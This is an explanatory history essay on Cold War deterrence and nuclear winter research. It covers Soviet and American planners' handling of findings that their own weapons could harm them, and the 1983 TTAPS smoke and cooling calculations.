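# Nuclear winter research and how militaries view weapons that could destroy their user

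## How deterrence works and what makes a weapon self-destructive

Nuclear winter is the severe cooling and darkness, lasting from weeks to years, that smoke from fires could cause after a nuclear war. Scientists calculated in the early 1980s that a large nuclear attack might bring disaster on the attacker's country even if the victim never fired back. Their work raised the question of whether militaries would stop wanting a weapon if using it would ruin them. The question has returned with artificial intelligence, because operators might lose control of an AI weapon and suffer the consequences themselves.

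Nuclear-armed states spend large sums on weapons they hope never to fire. Such a weapon can seem worth having even if firing it would be a catastrophe for its owner. How far that reasoning applies depends on what the weapons are for.

### The logic of deterrence

The official rationale for nuclear weapons is deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening a response that would harm the attacker more than the attack would benefit it. Alexander Haig, President Reagan's first secretary of state, called deterrence the "only rational military strategy for the modern age" in *Address by Secretary of State Haig* (1982). According to Scouras, Ice and Proper in *Nuclear Winter, Nuclear Strategy, Nuclear Risk* (2023), the threat requires both the capability to inflict "unacceptable" damage and the will to do it. Deterrence depends on how the adversary perceives both.

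Suppose an attacker expects to gain G from an attack, puts the probability of retaliation at p, and would lose C if retaliation came. Deterrence holds when pC > G. The defender can raise C by building more or larger weapons, or raise p by making the threat more believable.

An attacker can try to reduce the retaliation it would face by launching a first strike, which aims to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them. A perfect first strike would prevent any retaliation. Weinberger and Draper (1983), an exchange of letters between Reagan's defence secretary and a historian who criticised his policy, partly concerned this danger. Caspar Weinberger wrote that the Soviet Union had four to five accurate warheads on its SS-18 and SS-19 missiles for every American missile silo. He also recalled that the US Pacific Fleet had failed to deter Japan in 1941 because Japan's leaders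 thought they could destroy it in one blow.

Robert McNamara, defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, thought a successful first strike much harder to achieve. In a 1986 interview, WGBH's *Nuclear vs. Conventional Deterrent in Europe*, he said that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 the United States had about 5,000 strategic warheads against some 300 Soviet ones. Neither he nor President Kennedy saw any way to destroy enough of the 300, and the survivors might have killed several million Americans. (First strike is a narrower term than first use, which covers any decision to fire a nuclear weapon before the enemy does, even a single shell on a battlefield.)

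Extended deterrence, a promise to use one's own nuclear weapons in defence of an ally, makes it harder to keep p high. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling observed that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt whether they would defend France. NATO responded in 1967 by adopting "flexible response", under which it would meet an attack with a similar level of force and keep the option of escalating to nuclear weapons. Haig therefore refused to promise no first use, a pledge he thought "tantamount to making Europe safe for conventional aggression", meaning non-nuclear attack.

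By the early 1980s, both superpowers had the capability that deterrence requires. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) lists 22,886 American warheads for 1982 and 23,305 for 1983. Soviet figures are outsiders' estimates. A table by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen in CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009* gives about 34,000 Soviet warheads for 1982 and 36,000 for 1983. Kristensen and Norris's *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (2013) puts the peak world total at more than 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s.

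These warheads differed greatly in yield, the energy of the explosion, measured in kilotons or megatons (thousands or millions of tons) of TNT. Scouras and colleagues class a fifteen-kiloton weapon as low-yield, although the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima was about that size. A one-megaton warhead releases nearly seventy times as much energy, but its blast reaches only about four times as far, because the radius of destruction grows roughly with the cube root of the yield.

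### Three ways a weapon can hurt its user

Retaliation is the most familiar way a nuclear attack could ruin the attacker, and it is usually what people mean when they call nuclear war suicidal. Theodore Draper wanted enough weapons to survive an attack that retaliation would make nuclear war "self-destructive to the aggressor". McNamara described NATO's only plan for a failure of deterrence as "committing suicide". But this harm depends on the enemy. It shrinks if a first strike works, defences stop the missiles or the enemy's leaders lose their nerve, so fear of retaliation can give planners reasons to buy more weapons.

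Accidents and blowback cause damage near the weapon's user. At Loos in 1915, the wind carried some of the British army's chlorine gas back over British trenches. A bomb may fall from the aircraft carrying it, or an officer may fire without orders. Armed forces usually treat such dangers as engineering and discipline problems. McNamara's Pentagon, for example, fitted American warheads in Europe with permissive action links, locks that prevented anyone in the field from arming a warhead without an input from the president. European critics complained that the Americans were locking up the weapons. The locks made the warheads safer to own, and thousands stayed in Europe.

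A weapon can also harm its user simply by being used, without any enemy action or malfunction. Only a weapon that could do grave harm in this way is self-destructive in the strict sense. Nuclear winter would be such a harm, because the smoke would spread over the attacker's country too. Another would be a contagious disease that an army released and could not contain. Scouras and colleagues reject biological weapons as a substitute for nuclear retaliation partly because they are largely uncontrollable.

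Let H be the harm that the attacker's own weapons would do to the attacker. The attacker now loses by attacking when H + pC > G. If H alone is larger than G, the attacker loses even when p is zero, whether because of a flawless first strike or a perfect missile defence. Holding back for fear of this self-inflicted harm is called self-deterrence.

H depends on how many warheads are used and what they are fired at. Scouras and colleagues expect that many small nuclear wars would not significantly affect the climate, though any of them could escalate into attacks on cities with the full arsenals of the major powers. A missile might be self-destructive if it were one of several thousand fired at cities, but not if it were one of a handful fired at ships. A military that accepts the science can therefore either give up the weapon or plan to use it differently.

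### Fighting value and threat value

A weapon that is useless in battle may still greatly benefit its owner. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, another chapter of the same book, Schelling distinguished brute force, which takes or holds something directly, from the power to hurt, which changes what other people choose to do. Unlike brute force, which has to be used to succeed, the power to hurt works best when held in reserve, and a successful threat does not have to be carried out. Schelling pointed out that killing a hundred million people in reply to a Soviet attack would not stop the attack, especially if the killing came afterwards. The prospect of such retaliation might still deter the attack.

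A weapon's fighting value is what its owner accomplishes by using it, and its threat value is what the owner gains from other people's fear that it will be used. McNamara came to believe that nuclear weapons had only threat value. In a 1983 article, which Draper quoted in The New York Review of Books, he called them "totally useless—except only to deter one's opponent from using them", though he still considered them absolutely necessary for that purpose.

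A threat can deter even when carrying it out would destroy the person who makes it. Schelling illustrated this with a chemist in Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent* who supplies explosives to anarchists and walks freely past the London police. He keeps one hand on a rubber ball in his pocket, and squeezing it would blow up everyone nearby, himself included. The device is absurd as a weapon for fighting, but it protects him as long as the police believe he would squeeze the ball. The harm to himself matters only because it affects whether they believe this.

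Schelling thought that a government which must appear responsible could not cultivate a reputation for impetuosity forever, and had to arrange matters so that it could not easily back down. McNamara said some Europeans thought deterrence worked best if Soviet leaders believed they faced madmen. He saw a worse problem with this approach, which was that in a crisis the obvious way to deal with madmen is to strike them first.

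Weinberger doubted that a weapon could have threat value without fighting value. He told Draper that if American forces "cannot be used effectively, if necessary, neither can they credibly deter". Draper answered that the only effective use of nuclear forces was to prevent their use. If Weinberger was right, proof that a weapon would wreck its user's country would reduce both its fighting value and its threat value. On Schelling's account, the proof would weaken the threat only to the extent that other people stopped believing it.

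Military officers may lean towards Weinberger's side by temperament. According to *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, they understand deterrence but are uneasy with the idea that their business is threatening people. Draper did not think the threat of first use was empty. In The New York Review of Books, he noted that four authors who wanted NATO to renounce first use also wanted stronger conventional forces in Europe. If NATO needed those forces to make up for losing the threat, the threat must have had some military value.

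Scouras and colleagues argue that the truth about nuclear winter directly affects the value of nuclear weapons for fighting in many scenarios, since smoke will cool the ground regardless of what generals think. They argue that it affects the weapons' value for deterrence, and for intimidation in a crisis, only through what leaders believe.

A defender who fears nuclear winter has a reason not to retaliate, because retaliation would add more smoke. An attacker who knows of this fear will lower p, the estimated chance of retaliation. If the attacker does not share the fear, H does not discourage the attack, and deterrence weakens. Scouras and colleagues therefore conclude that each side gains if only the other side worries about nuclear winter. If both sides worry, the effect on deterrence is harder to predict, because the attacker fears the effects of the attack itself more and retaliation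 less.

### How to recognise a change in military views

Perceived military value means how useful officials and officers think a weapon is. Outsiders have to infer it from private assessments, public doctrine, target plans, purchases, force size and treaties, all of which can be misleading.

Of the possible effects of nuclear winter research, changes in force size are the easiest to measure but also among the easiest to misread. The American stockpile fell by more than a quarter, from 31,255 warheads in 1967 to 22,886 in 1982, before nuclear winter had become an issue. Later cuts can therefore count as an effect of the research only if other evidence links them to it.

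Governments buy weapons for political as well as military reasons. McNamara said there was no military rationale for the 7,000 tactical (short-range, battlefield) nuclear weapons that NATO settled on in the 1960s. Planners in the 1950s had aimed for about 15,000, a number he thought was arbitrary. When he cancelled Skybolt, an American missile he considered "a pile of junk", he caused a political crisis in Britain, whose government had counted on it to keep an independent nuclear force. He thought Britain's objective was much more political than military.

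Target plans come closest to recording how officers would fight, but they are usually secret. A military that took the danger of smoke seriously could choose lower yields, change the height at which warheads explode, or remove cities and other flammable places from its target lists. Yields did fall, but Scouras and colleagues attribute both lower yields and smaller arsenals to better accuracy, arms control and the end of the Cold War. An accurate missile can destroy its target with a smaller warhead, so militaries had a reason to lower yields even if they weren't concerned about the climate.

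A state can sign a public, binding treaty without changing its mind about what makes deterrence stable. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) describes START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear arms, as reflecting the triumph of the American conception of stability over the Soviet one, although the treaty looks like the product of a shared understanding.

Officials' private assessments are better evidence of what they believe than their public statements, though those beliefs may not change what they do. The Warsaw Pact records that accompany the National Security Archive's *Soviets Planned Nuclear First Strike to Preempt West, Documents Show* (2005) include East European views that plans for nuclear war were futile. The Polish leader scoffed at the idea that anyone would be drinking coffee in Paris less than a week into such a war, but Moscow's allies still went along with the plans.

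Public doctrine is the most plentiful evidence but, on its own, the weakest. Time's *Soviet nuclear strategy has aroused U.S. suspicions* reported that in 1982 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev promised the United Nations that his country would not be the first to use nuclear weapons. Warsaw Pact documents from 1977 and 1978 contain plans to use them first, ostensibly to pre-empt the West, and then to fight and win the war. Those documents predate the pledge, so they don't show whether the plans remained in place afterward. But CIA analysts who studied authoritative Warsaw Pact writings judged that Soviet leaders would approve first use to pre-empt large-scale use by NATO or to prevent a general defeat.

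American statements are open to similar doubts. In May 1983 Weinberger wrote that the United States was not arming to "prevail" in a protracted nuclear war. Draper replied by quoting a leaked guidance document that Weinberger had approved in March 1982, under which American nuclear forces "must prevail even under the condition of prolonged war". Weinberger objected that selective quotation distorted the document and insisted that secret and public policy were the same. Readers without access to the full text could not tell who was right.

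Officials rarely speak about nuclear weapons just to describe what they think. *Sole Purpose Is Not No First Use* (Narang and Panda, 2021) notes that allies care a great deal about what Washington says, because their survival may depend on it, while adversaries pay more attention to what American forces can do. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) observes that governments also tend to leave their nuclear statements and actions ambiguous.

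Officials have even stronger incentives to mislead when a weapon is self-destructive. An official who privately fears the consequences of using it has reason to keep quiet, because admitting the fear would weaken the threat. Another who has no such fear may publicly claim to have it, hoping to frighten the other side's public. Neither silence nor expressed alarm is therefore good evidence of what an official believes.

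Adversaries themselves seem to discount such talk. Talmadge, Michelini and Narang (2024), in *When Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, studied reactions to no-first-use pledges by the Soviet Union, China and India. Their evidence suggests that rivals find a pledge credible only when relations are already fairly good or when the pledging country's military cannot strike first. Statements are more credible when a government gives something up to support them, for instance by scrapping a weapon it could have kept.

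## What military planners knew before 1982

Armies had to deal with weapons that harmed their own side long before anyone calculated how smoke from a nuclear war would affect the climate. In 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons, citing the danger of losing control of them.

### Poison gas and germs

The British army made its first gas attack at Loos on 25 September 1915, releasing about 140 tonnes of chlorine from cylinders. Some of the gas blew back and injured more than 2,000 British soldiers, though it killed fewer than ten. British commanders concluded that they needed a better way to deliver gas. They came to rely more on mortars and artillery shells, which released it at a distance, and kept using gas until the war ended.

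President Richard Nixon took the opposite course with biological weapons on 25 November 1969, when he renounced them, ordered the disposal of American stocks and confined research to defence. One reason he gave was the harm they could do to their own user. He said that such weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might start global epidemics.

But the United States gave up little military value when Nixon renounced biological weapons. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, weather can ruin an attack, and American commanders had never relied on such weapons in battle. Nixon did not need them as a deterrent either. His speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that he would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Nixon's stated reason also fitted the American arsenal poorly, since most of its agents, such as anthrax and tularaemia, do not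 spread from person to person.

Nixon kept nuclear weapons, even though nobody could control their fallout, because he thought the country's safety depended on them. The danger of losing control therefore probably made it easier to give up biological weapons, which few officers wanted, but would not have been enough by itself. The Soviet government drew a different conclusion from the same biology. It signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its programme and worked on contagious diseases, including smallpox.

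### Soviet models of nuclear war

A decade before the first nuclear winter papers, Soviet analysts studied how nuclear weapons might harm the country that used them. Most of what outsiders know about this work comes from *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study that the contractor BDM wrote for the Pentagon. John Hines, a former US Army officer and government analyst, interviewed Soviet officers, weapons designers and party officials, mostly between 1990 and 1994.

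Almost no documents back up these recollections. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995), a doctoral thesis based on the same interviews, described repeated failed attempts to get useful material from the Defence Ministry and Communist Party archives, where papers later than 1963 were virtually inaccessible. Hines warned that people remember the past selectively, often in ways that defend or promote themselves. To limit the problem, he put the same questions to people from rival organisations and tried to interview them alone. He taped some conversations but reconstructed others from notes.

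Colonel-General Andrian Danilevich served on the General Staff, the Soviet military's central planning body, from 1964 to 1990 and led the group that wrote its top-secret manual on strategy. He told Hines and colleagues that early Soviet missiles missed their targets by two or three kilometres and that the country could launch only 200 to 250 of them. Planners therefore aimed at the largest American cities. They chose mostly ground bursts, which throw up radioactive dust, so that fallout would contaminate the whole United States. It did not occur to them that the fallout would eventually reach the Soviet Union, and nobody had researched the question.

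Vitalii Tsygichko, an artillery officer turned mathematician, headed a department that modelled large-scale war at a military intelligence institute serving the General Staff from 1967 to 1977. He said that this research began in 1971 and 1972, when the General Staff studied what a global nuclear exchange would do to the climate and how far it would spread contamination. The General Staff expected serious harm to the Soviet Union and the rest of the northern hemisphere. Analysts sent a memo to the Defence Ministry and the party's Central Committee, which ignored it.

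Tsygichko told Hines that the American astronomer Carl Sagan had not been the first to discover nuclear winter, but his account does not fully support that claim. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, accept that Soviet military analysts discussed the idea years before American scientists wrote about it, but add in a note that Tsygichko did not mention fire. The General Staff could therefore have foreseen damage to the climate without finding the smoke effect that American scientists described in 1983. The dates are also uncertain, since Hines elsewhere placed the studies of atmospheric effects in 1968 and 1972. The result also did not isolate the harm that Soviet weapons alone would cause, because both sides fire in a global exchange.

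A second project came much closer to doing that. In 1972 and 1973 Tsygichko's institute modelled nuclear war in Europe, including the basic Soviet plan to hit every NATO airfield with a nuclear weapon. According to the model, those strikes would heavily contaminate the continent, and because Europe's prevailing winds blow eastward, the worst effects would fall on the Warsaw Pact's own troops and on the territory behind them, in Eastern Europe and the western Soviet Union. The Pact would soon find it much harder to continue the war, and its civilians would suffer for years. All of this would happen even if NATO did not fire back, so the plan was self-destructive in the strict sense.

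Analysts also used the models to test whether nuclear weapons would help a Soviet offensive, by asking how much nuclear fire a front (a group of several armies) could absorb and still advance. They started with both sides firing 20 per cent of the weapons available at front level, then reduced the share step by step. They stopped at 2 per cent because even then the losses halted all movement for two days while the surviving commanders worked out whether they could resume. If the models were right, a nuclear exchange would stall the offensive even if nobody worried about fallout.

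Tsygichko said his institute and the General Staff's Main Operations Directorate spent another six months checking the model of Europe and confirmed it. General Makhmut Gareev challenged the findings. His own calculations predicted losses small enough for operations to continue.

According to Hines's summary, the analysts thought nuclear use was "operationally counter-productive and generally self-destructive". The wording is his, written in English from notes of a conversation in Russian. It combines separate dangers, since the airfield study dealt with harm from Soviet weapons, while the studies of a front and of a global war also included the enemy's weapons.

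### How senior officers buried the findings

Tsygichko, then a lieutenant colonel, briefed the chief of the General Staff, Viktor Kulikov, on the European model in 1973. Kulikov told him to change the conclusions or face forced retirement. Tsygichko already had his doctorate and felt secure enough to refuse. Later that day the director of his institute asked him to be more flexible, and he refused again. He kept his job, but his superiors classified the findings so highly that few people could read them. Tsygichko was sure that Kulikov and his generals knew the findings were correct.

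Danilevich told a similar story about a 1972 exercise that simulated an American first strike. Officers told Brezhnev and his prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, that such a strike would kill 80 million citizens and destroy 85 per cent of the country's industry. They said radiation in the European part of the Soviet Union would reach 3,000 roentgens, several times a lethal dose. The exercise included three real missile launches with dummy warheads, and Brezhnev had to press the button. He turned pale, his hand shook, and he repeatedly asked the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, whether it was really only an exercise.

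Danilevich had written the summary of the underlying study. His superiors never published it, because they thought it would damage morale and resolve. Analysts adjusted later models to lower the predicted destruction, for example by assuming that some warheads would miss or fail to explode and that fewer would burst at ground level. Danilevich said the changes made nuclear war look more acceptable and encouraged a willingness to fight one.

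The exercise frightened Brezhnev by showing what American weapons would do, and planners responded by looking for ways to fire first. According to Danilevich, they then maximised the share of Soviet weapons used in a first strike, because they believed that whoever struck first would win. Burr and Savranskaya describe Soviet plans of this kind as pre-emption, an attack on an enemy who is already preparing to launch. On either reading, the exercise led planners to value speed more but did not lead them to value the missiles less.

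The commanders who would have fought in Europe did not receive even the softened version of Tsygichko's results. Tsygichko said they could not imagine a war without nuclear weapons and talked of attacking "to the thunder of nuclear strikes". Their exercise maps showed contamination as neat balloon shapes that an army could drive around. Tsygichko thought little of these generals, but Hines pointed out that the senior staff had kept them ignorant.

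Tsygichko gave several reasons for the secrecy. Officially admitting that nobody could win a nuclear war would have contradicted Marxist-Leninist doctrine, which held that socialism could. It would also have undermined the case for matching the United States weapon for weapon, on which a huge industry depended. He estimated that the military consumed 40 per cent of the Soviet Union's economic output. Cuts would have eliminated thousands of posts for officers and generals and threatened the military's dominant place in the state, and the people who had to approve the findings had the most to lose.

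This explanation is plausible, but it flatters the man who gave it by presenting him as the honest scientist whom self-interested generals ignored. Andrew Marshall, who sponsored the study and directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, wrote in September 1995 that he was not entirely satisfied with the report's findings and that Hines had left BDM before finishing it. Burr and Savranskaya infer that Marshall did not accept its argument that the arms industry largely determined the size of Soviet forces. His objection therefore weakens the explanation of why the Soviet Union kept building weapons, but it gives no particular reason to doubt that Tsygichko's models existed or that Kulikov suppressed them.

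Danilevich's testimony supports Tsygichko's, but the two accounts are not independent. Tsygichko had done much of his work under Danilevich's guidance, and he told Hines about Danilevich's role. The General Staff Academy's secret lectures from 1973 to 1975 are a better check because they were not written for an American interviewer. Hines found that the lectures showed little confidence in winning a nuclear war, though they also showed that Soviet forces trained to fight one.

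### What the officers believed, and what they bought

The interviews conflict on how many senior people understood the danger. On 13 December 1990 Tsygichko said Grechko and Kulikov both knew that nuclear use at any level would be catastrophic for the Soviet state. A week later he said that officers at Danilevich's level understood the effects well, that the chief of the General Staff had "some idea" of them, and that Dmitrii Ustinov, who became defence minister in 1976, did not really comprehend the destruction. Danilevich recalled that until the early 1980s his colleagues accepted that the country might survive a nuclear war and thought they could win one. In another interview he said the General Staff had firmly concluded by 1981 that nuclear use would be catastrophic.

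In 1992, Hines asked Danilevich how the leadership had realised that nuclear weapons had no military utility. Danilevich replied that neither the Politburo nor the General Staff had ever reached that conclusion. They had decided only that the weapons could not be used in the form and on the scale previously planned. Officers then looked for limited and selective strikes that could achieve military goals without causing "global ecological changes".

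Even Tsygichko did not think the findings made the weapons useless. He believed the Soviet Union would certainly lose if NATO used nuclear weapons first and Soviet forces did not quickly reply with everything they had. He also believed victory in such a war would be meaningless.

The research seems to have had no effect on weapons purchases. Danilevich said that when the Soviet Union resumed its missile build-up in 1975 and 1976, the main aim was to get ahead of the United States, and nobody considered the consequences of using the weapons both sides were building. Hines took this to confirm that the General Staff's studies did not influence decisions until the early 1980s.

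Planners measured their forces by the damage they could do to others. *Interviews and Discussions with Cold-War Era Planners and Analysts*, the study's collection of testimony, records Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, saying that destroying 40 to 45 per cent of the American economy would count as unacceptable damage. Tsygichko said that the General Staff concentrated on what it could do to the enemy, with a general hope that some pocket of civilisation would survive, perhaps in Siberia.

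### The briefing for Castro

The General Staff apparently once used the same kind of knowledge to change Fidel Castro's mind. Danilevich told Hines that in the early 1980s the Cuban leader pressed Moscow to take a tougher line against the United States, including possible nuclear strikes. The General Staff explained to him what a Soviet strike on the United States would do to Cuba's environment. Danilevich said that this changed Castro's position considerably.

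The story rests on Danilevich's memory, and he did not give a date or say which ecological effects the briefers described. If the story is accurate, it is a rare case of self-deterrence. Cuba is about 150 kilometres from Florida, so Soviet weapons exploding on American soil could have ruined Cuba even if no American missile landed there.

Castro was also unusually easy to persuade. The missiles were not his, and no Cuban ministry, factory or officer corps depended on them, so he lost little by dropping the idea. The General Staff, which did have a stake in the missiles, was willing to tell a foreign ally about the environmental damage when its own field commanders had trained for years on maps that made contamination look manageable.

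### What American planners counted

American war planners knew early on that fallout would cross borders. A declassified history published by Burr and Savranskaya describes SIOP-62, the first plan to combine all American strategic nuclear forces in one attack. The plan listed 1,043 aim points, 706 of them in the Soviet Union. The radiation would have exceeded the dose limits set by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top officers, and some officials feared for civilians in countries bordering the Communist bloc. The planners kept the attack but tried to use fewer surface bursts in Eastern Europe, except where they saw a military necessity.

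Military planners paid much less attention to fire than to blast. Lynn Eden, a Stanford researcher, traced this neglect in *Whole World on Fire* (2003) to habits that American air planners formed before the Second World War. Their doctrine was precision bombing, which meant destroying a particular factory or rail yard. To plan such a raid, an officer needs to know how much blast will knock down a given structure. Planners applied this approach to the atomic bomb and kept concentrating on blast, despite the huge fires at Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

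Blast was also easier to predict. It depends mostly on the yield and the distance from the explosion, whereas the spread of a fire depends on weather, building materials and what people have stored indoors. Some researchers tried to model fire damage, but this uncertainty, along with resistance within the military establishment, slowed their work.

Eden argued that, with fire included, nuclear weapons could be two to five times as lethal as official models predicted. According to *Whole World on Fire*, a summary by CISAC, Eden's research centre at Stanford, the government consequently built far more warheads, and far more destructive ones, than its own war plans required. Planners asked for more weapons because they underestimated the damage each would do. They also had little reason to ask what the smoke would do, because their damage estimates left out the fires that would produce it.

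Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who had studied nuclear targeting, gave the book a hostile review in Physics Today in 2005. He thought Eden and her collaborator Theodore Postol could explain the omission only by alleging a conspiracy to hide the truth. In his letter to the magazine, John Lewis (2005, *Book Review on Fire*) objected that Eden had provided useful and verifiable history, and that Zimmerman had dismissed its real message about organisational dysfunction because he disliked its attack on the nuclear establishment. Eden's account does not require a conspiracy, because an organisation can leave out an effect for decades if its doctrine, training and calculating methods all developed around a different one.

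The American government, unlike the Soviet General Staff, published some of its worrying findings about nuclear war. In 1975 the National Academy of Sciences reported on the worldwide effects of a war in which the two sides exploded about 10,000 megatons. Large fireballs create nitrogen oxides and carry them into the stratosphere, where they destroy ozone, the gas that shields living things from ultraviolet light. The academy estimated that such a war could remove 30 to 70 per cent of the ozone over the northern hemisphere, and that most of it would return within a few years. It considered the cooling effect of dust but not that of smoke from burning cities, and it expected only minor changes in climate.

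The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which had requested the study, warned in a booklet the same year that a massive attack might seriously damage the attacker's own country "even without a nuclear response by the country attacked". This was eight years before nuclear winter became public, but the armed forces did not rebuild their war plans around the warning. The ozone problem became less severe as yields fell, because the fireballs of smaller warheads carried less nitrogen oxide into the ozone layer.

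## The nuclear winter calculations and their revision, 1982 to 1991

The National Academy of Sciences had left smoke out of its 1975 study. The omission came to light after the Swedish journal Ambio commissioned Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist, in 1981 to write about how a nuclear war would affect the ozone layer. Crutzen and a colleague, John Birks, extended the work to air pollution from fires. In their 1982 paper they speculated, from records of past forest fires, that a war might burn a million square kilometres of forest, and that the smoke could dim the sun over most of the northern hemisphere. They suspected that burning cities and oil stores would produce even more smoke. They expected famine and disease among the survivors but did not calculate whether the smoke would warm or cool the ground.

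Five American scientists who had studied volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts and dust storms on Mars took up that question. Spacecraft had recorded the upper air on Mars growing much hotter during these storms, and the ground much colder. Their paper *Nuclear winter* (Turco, Toon and colleagues, 1983), published in December 1983, gave the first estimate of how cold the Earth might become after a nuclear war. It is known as TTAPS, from the authors' initials.

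The calculation follows a sequence of steps. Warheads explode over their targets and start fires, the fires turn part of the fuel into smoke, and some of the smoke rises too high for rain to wash it out. The remaining smoke blocks sunlight, and the ground cools. The calculation multiplies most of the early steps together, so a factor-of-two error in the amount of fuel produces the same error in the amount of smoke.

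### From targets to smoke

The baseline war in TTAPS used 5,000 megatons, a large part of the two superpowers' arsenals. About 1,000 megatons exploded in the air over cities and industry, and the rest fell on military targets such as missile silos and air bases. Attacking a silo requires an explosion at or near the ground, which throws up dust. Cities burn best after an explosion in the air. The fireball's heat starts some fires directly, and the blast starts others by breaking gas pipes, rupturing fuel tanks and causing short circuits.

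*Nuclear winter*, a 1985 review by Levi and Rothman in Physics Today, lists the numbers TTAPS used for each kind of fire. Multiplying the numbers in each row of the table gives the smoke in teragrams (millions of tonnes).

| Where the fire burns | Area (km²) | Fuel burned (kg per m²) | Share of fuel that becomes smoke | Share of smoke left after rain | Smoke (teragrams) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
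| Forests | 500,000 | 5 | 3.2% | 100% | 81 |
| City centres | 12,000 | 100 | 2.3% | 50% | 14 |
| Rest of the cities | 228,000 | 15 | 4.5% | 75% | 115 |

The outer districts of cities, for example, supply 3,420 teragrams of fuel, of which 4.5 per cent becomes smoke. Rain triggered by the fire washes out a quarter of that smoke, leaving 115 teragrams. The three rows add up to 210 teragrams, and long-smouldering fires bring the total to about 225. Cities therefore produce most of the smoke, although only a fifth of the explosive power falls on them.

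City centres have a separate row because TTAPS assumed that firestorms would break out there. In a firestorm, hot air rises so strongly that it draws in wind from every side, and the fire consumes nearly everything within it. The fire also creates its own rain cloud, which is how black rain came to fall on Hiroshima in 1945. TTAPS assumed that such rain would remove half the smoke from a firestorm.

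Smoke lasts longer the higher it rises. Rain normally clears it within a few weeks from the troposphere, the lower layer of the atmosphere where weather occurs. The stratosphere above has almost no rain, and fine particles can stay there for a year or more. *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I*, a study by the international scientific committee SCOPE, says that a modern city burning all at once could release 100,000 watts per square metre, ten to a hundred times the sunlight that the ground absorbs. That heat would drive smoke far up into the troposphere. TTAPS placed most of the smoke there and much of the dust in the stratosphere, so in its results smoke caused the most severe cooling and dust prolonged it.

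### How much light gets through

The next step is simple enough to do by hand. The northern hemisphere covers about 255 million square kilometres. If 225 teragrams of smoke spread evenly over it, each square metre of ground has about 0.88 grams overhead. Levi and Rothman list the absorption of TTAPS smoke as 2 square metres per gram, which means that a gram absorbs as much light as a black sheet of that size. Multiplying the two gives the absorption optical depth:

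τ = 2 × 0.88 ≈ 1.8

The share of light that passes straight down through the layer is e^(−1.8), or about 17 per cent.

But the sun is rarely overhead, and slanting light has to cross more smoke. Turco, Toon and their TTAPS colleagues allow for this in *Climate and Smoke*, their 1990 reassessment of their own work, by multiplying the optical depth by √3, about 1.73. That leaves e^(−3.1), or about 5 per cent, of the light. This agrees well with the CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), which describes the baseline as a case where smoke removes more than 95 per cent of the sunlight over the northern mid-latitudes for over a week.

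Turco and colleagues give the absorption coefficient in the original studies as 1.5 to 2 square metres per gram of smoke. Using 1.5 rather than 2 lowers the optical depth to 1.3 and doubles the light reaching the ground, to about 10 per cent. TTAPS assumed that soot made up only 10 to 20 per cent of the smoke's mass. Pure soot has a coefficient of about 7 square metres per gram, so a teragram of soot darkens the sky far more than a teragram of smoke.

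The hand calculation also leaves out scattering. Particles absorb some of the light that strikes them and deflect the rest, much of which still reaches the ground as diffuse light. Dust, for example, scatters light strongly and absorbs little. Tarter, MacCracken and colleagues (1983), in *LLNL Study of the Global-Scale Physical Effects of a Nuclear Exchange*, calculated that after a few weeks the dust in the stratosphere would cut the direct beam by about 60 per cent, but the total light passing through by only about 15 per cent.

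An optical depth that counts both scattering and absorption is larger than one that counts absorption alone, and using it in e^(−τ) to estimate the sunlight reaching the ground makes the ground seem much darker than it would be. Using absorption alone makes the ground seem slightly too bright, because scattering sends some light back to space and lengthens the path of the rest through the soot, so the soot absorbs more of it. Two papers may therefore give quite different optical depths for the same smoke.

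### From darkness to cold

Greenhouse gases let sunlight in and trap outgoing heat. Soot does the reverse, because it absorbs visible light roughly ten times as strongly as the infrared radiation the ground emits. A high layer of soot warms the air around it, while the ground below receives little sunlight and keeps losing heat to space.

TTAPS calculated the cooling with a one-dimensional model, which treated the whole hemisphere as a single column of air where conditions varied only with height. The model assumed that smoke covered the hemisphere evenly from the first day, that sunlight stayed at its annual average, and that no wind carried heat in from the sea. In the baseline war, the land cooled by 30 to 35°C within a few weeks and reached about −20°C. Temperatures stayed below freezing for about three months and took around a year to return to normal. Across the large wars that the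 group modeled, land temperatures fell to between −15 and −25°C.

These figures describe a planet without oceans. Because water holds a lot of heat, TTAPS also included a run with an ocean surface, and estimated that the temperature drop would be about 30 per cent smaller in the middle of a continent and 70 per cent smaller near a coast. A fall of 35°C becomes roughly 25°C inland and 10°C by the sea, still enough to bring frost to much of the interior in summer. Part of the difference between the 35°C figure and later, milder results was a correction that TTAPS had already made, but newspaper readers who saw only the larger number could easily think the later results had overturned the study.

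Hundreds of megatons of nuclear tests had not chilled the Earth. In his Foreign Affairs article *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, Sagan wrote that this was because the tests took place over many years and in deserts, tundra and coral atolls, where they set no fires.

The same reasoning led to the most disputed result in TTAPS. If fires matter more than explosive power, a small attack on the right targets could be as bad as a large one. TTAPS modelled a 100-megaton attack on city centres, using 1,000 warheads of 100 kilotons each. In the model, this attack used 2 per cent of the baseline's explosive power and made about 60 per cent as much smoke, but cooled the land just as sharply. Sagan relied heavily on this result when he argued for very deep cuts in nuclear arsenals.

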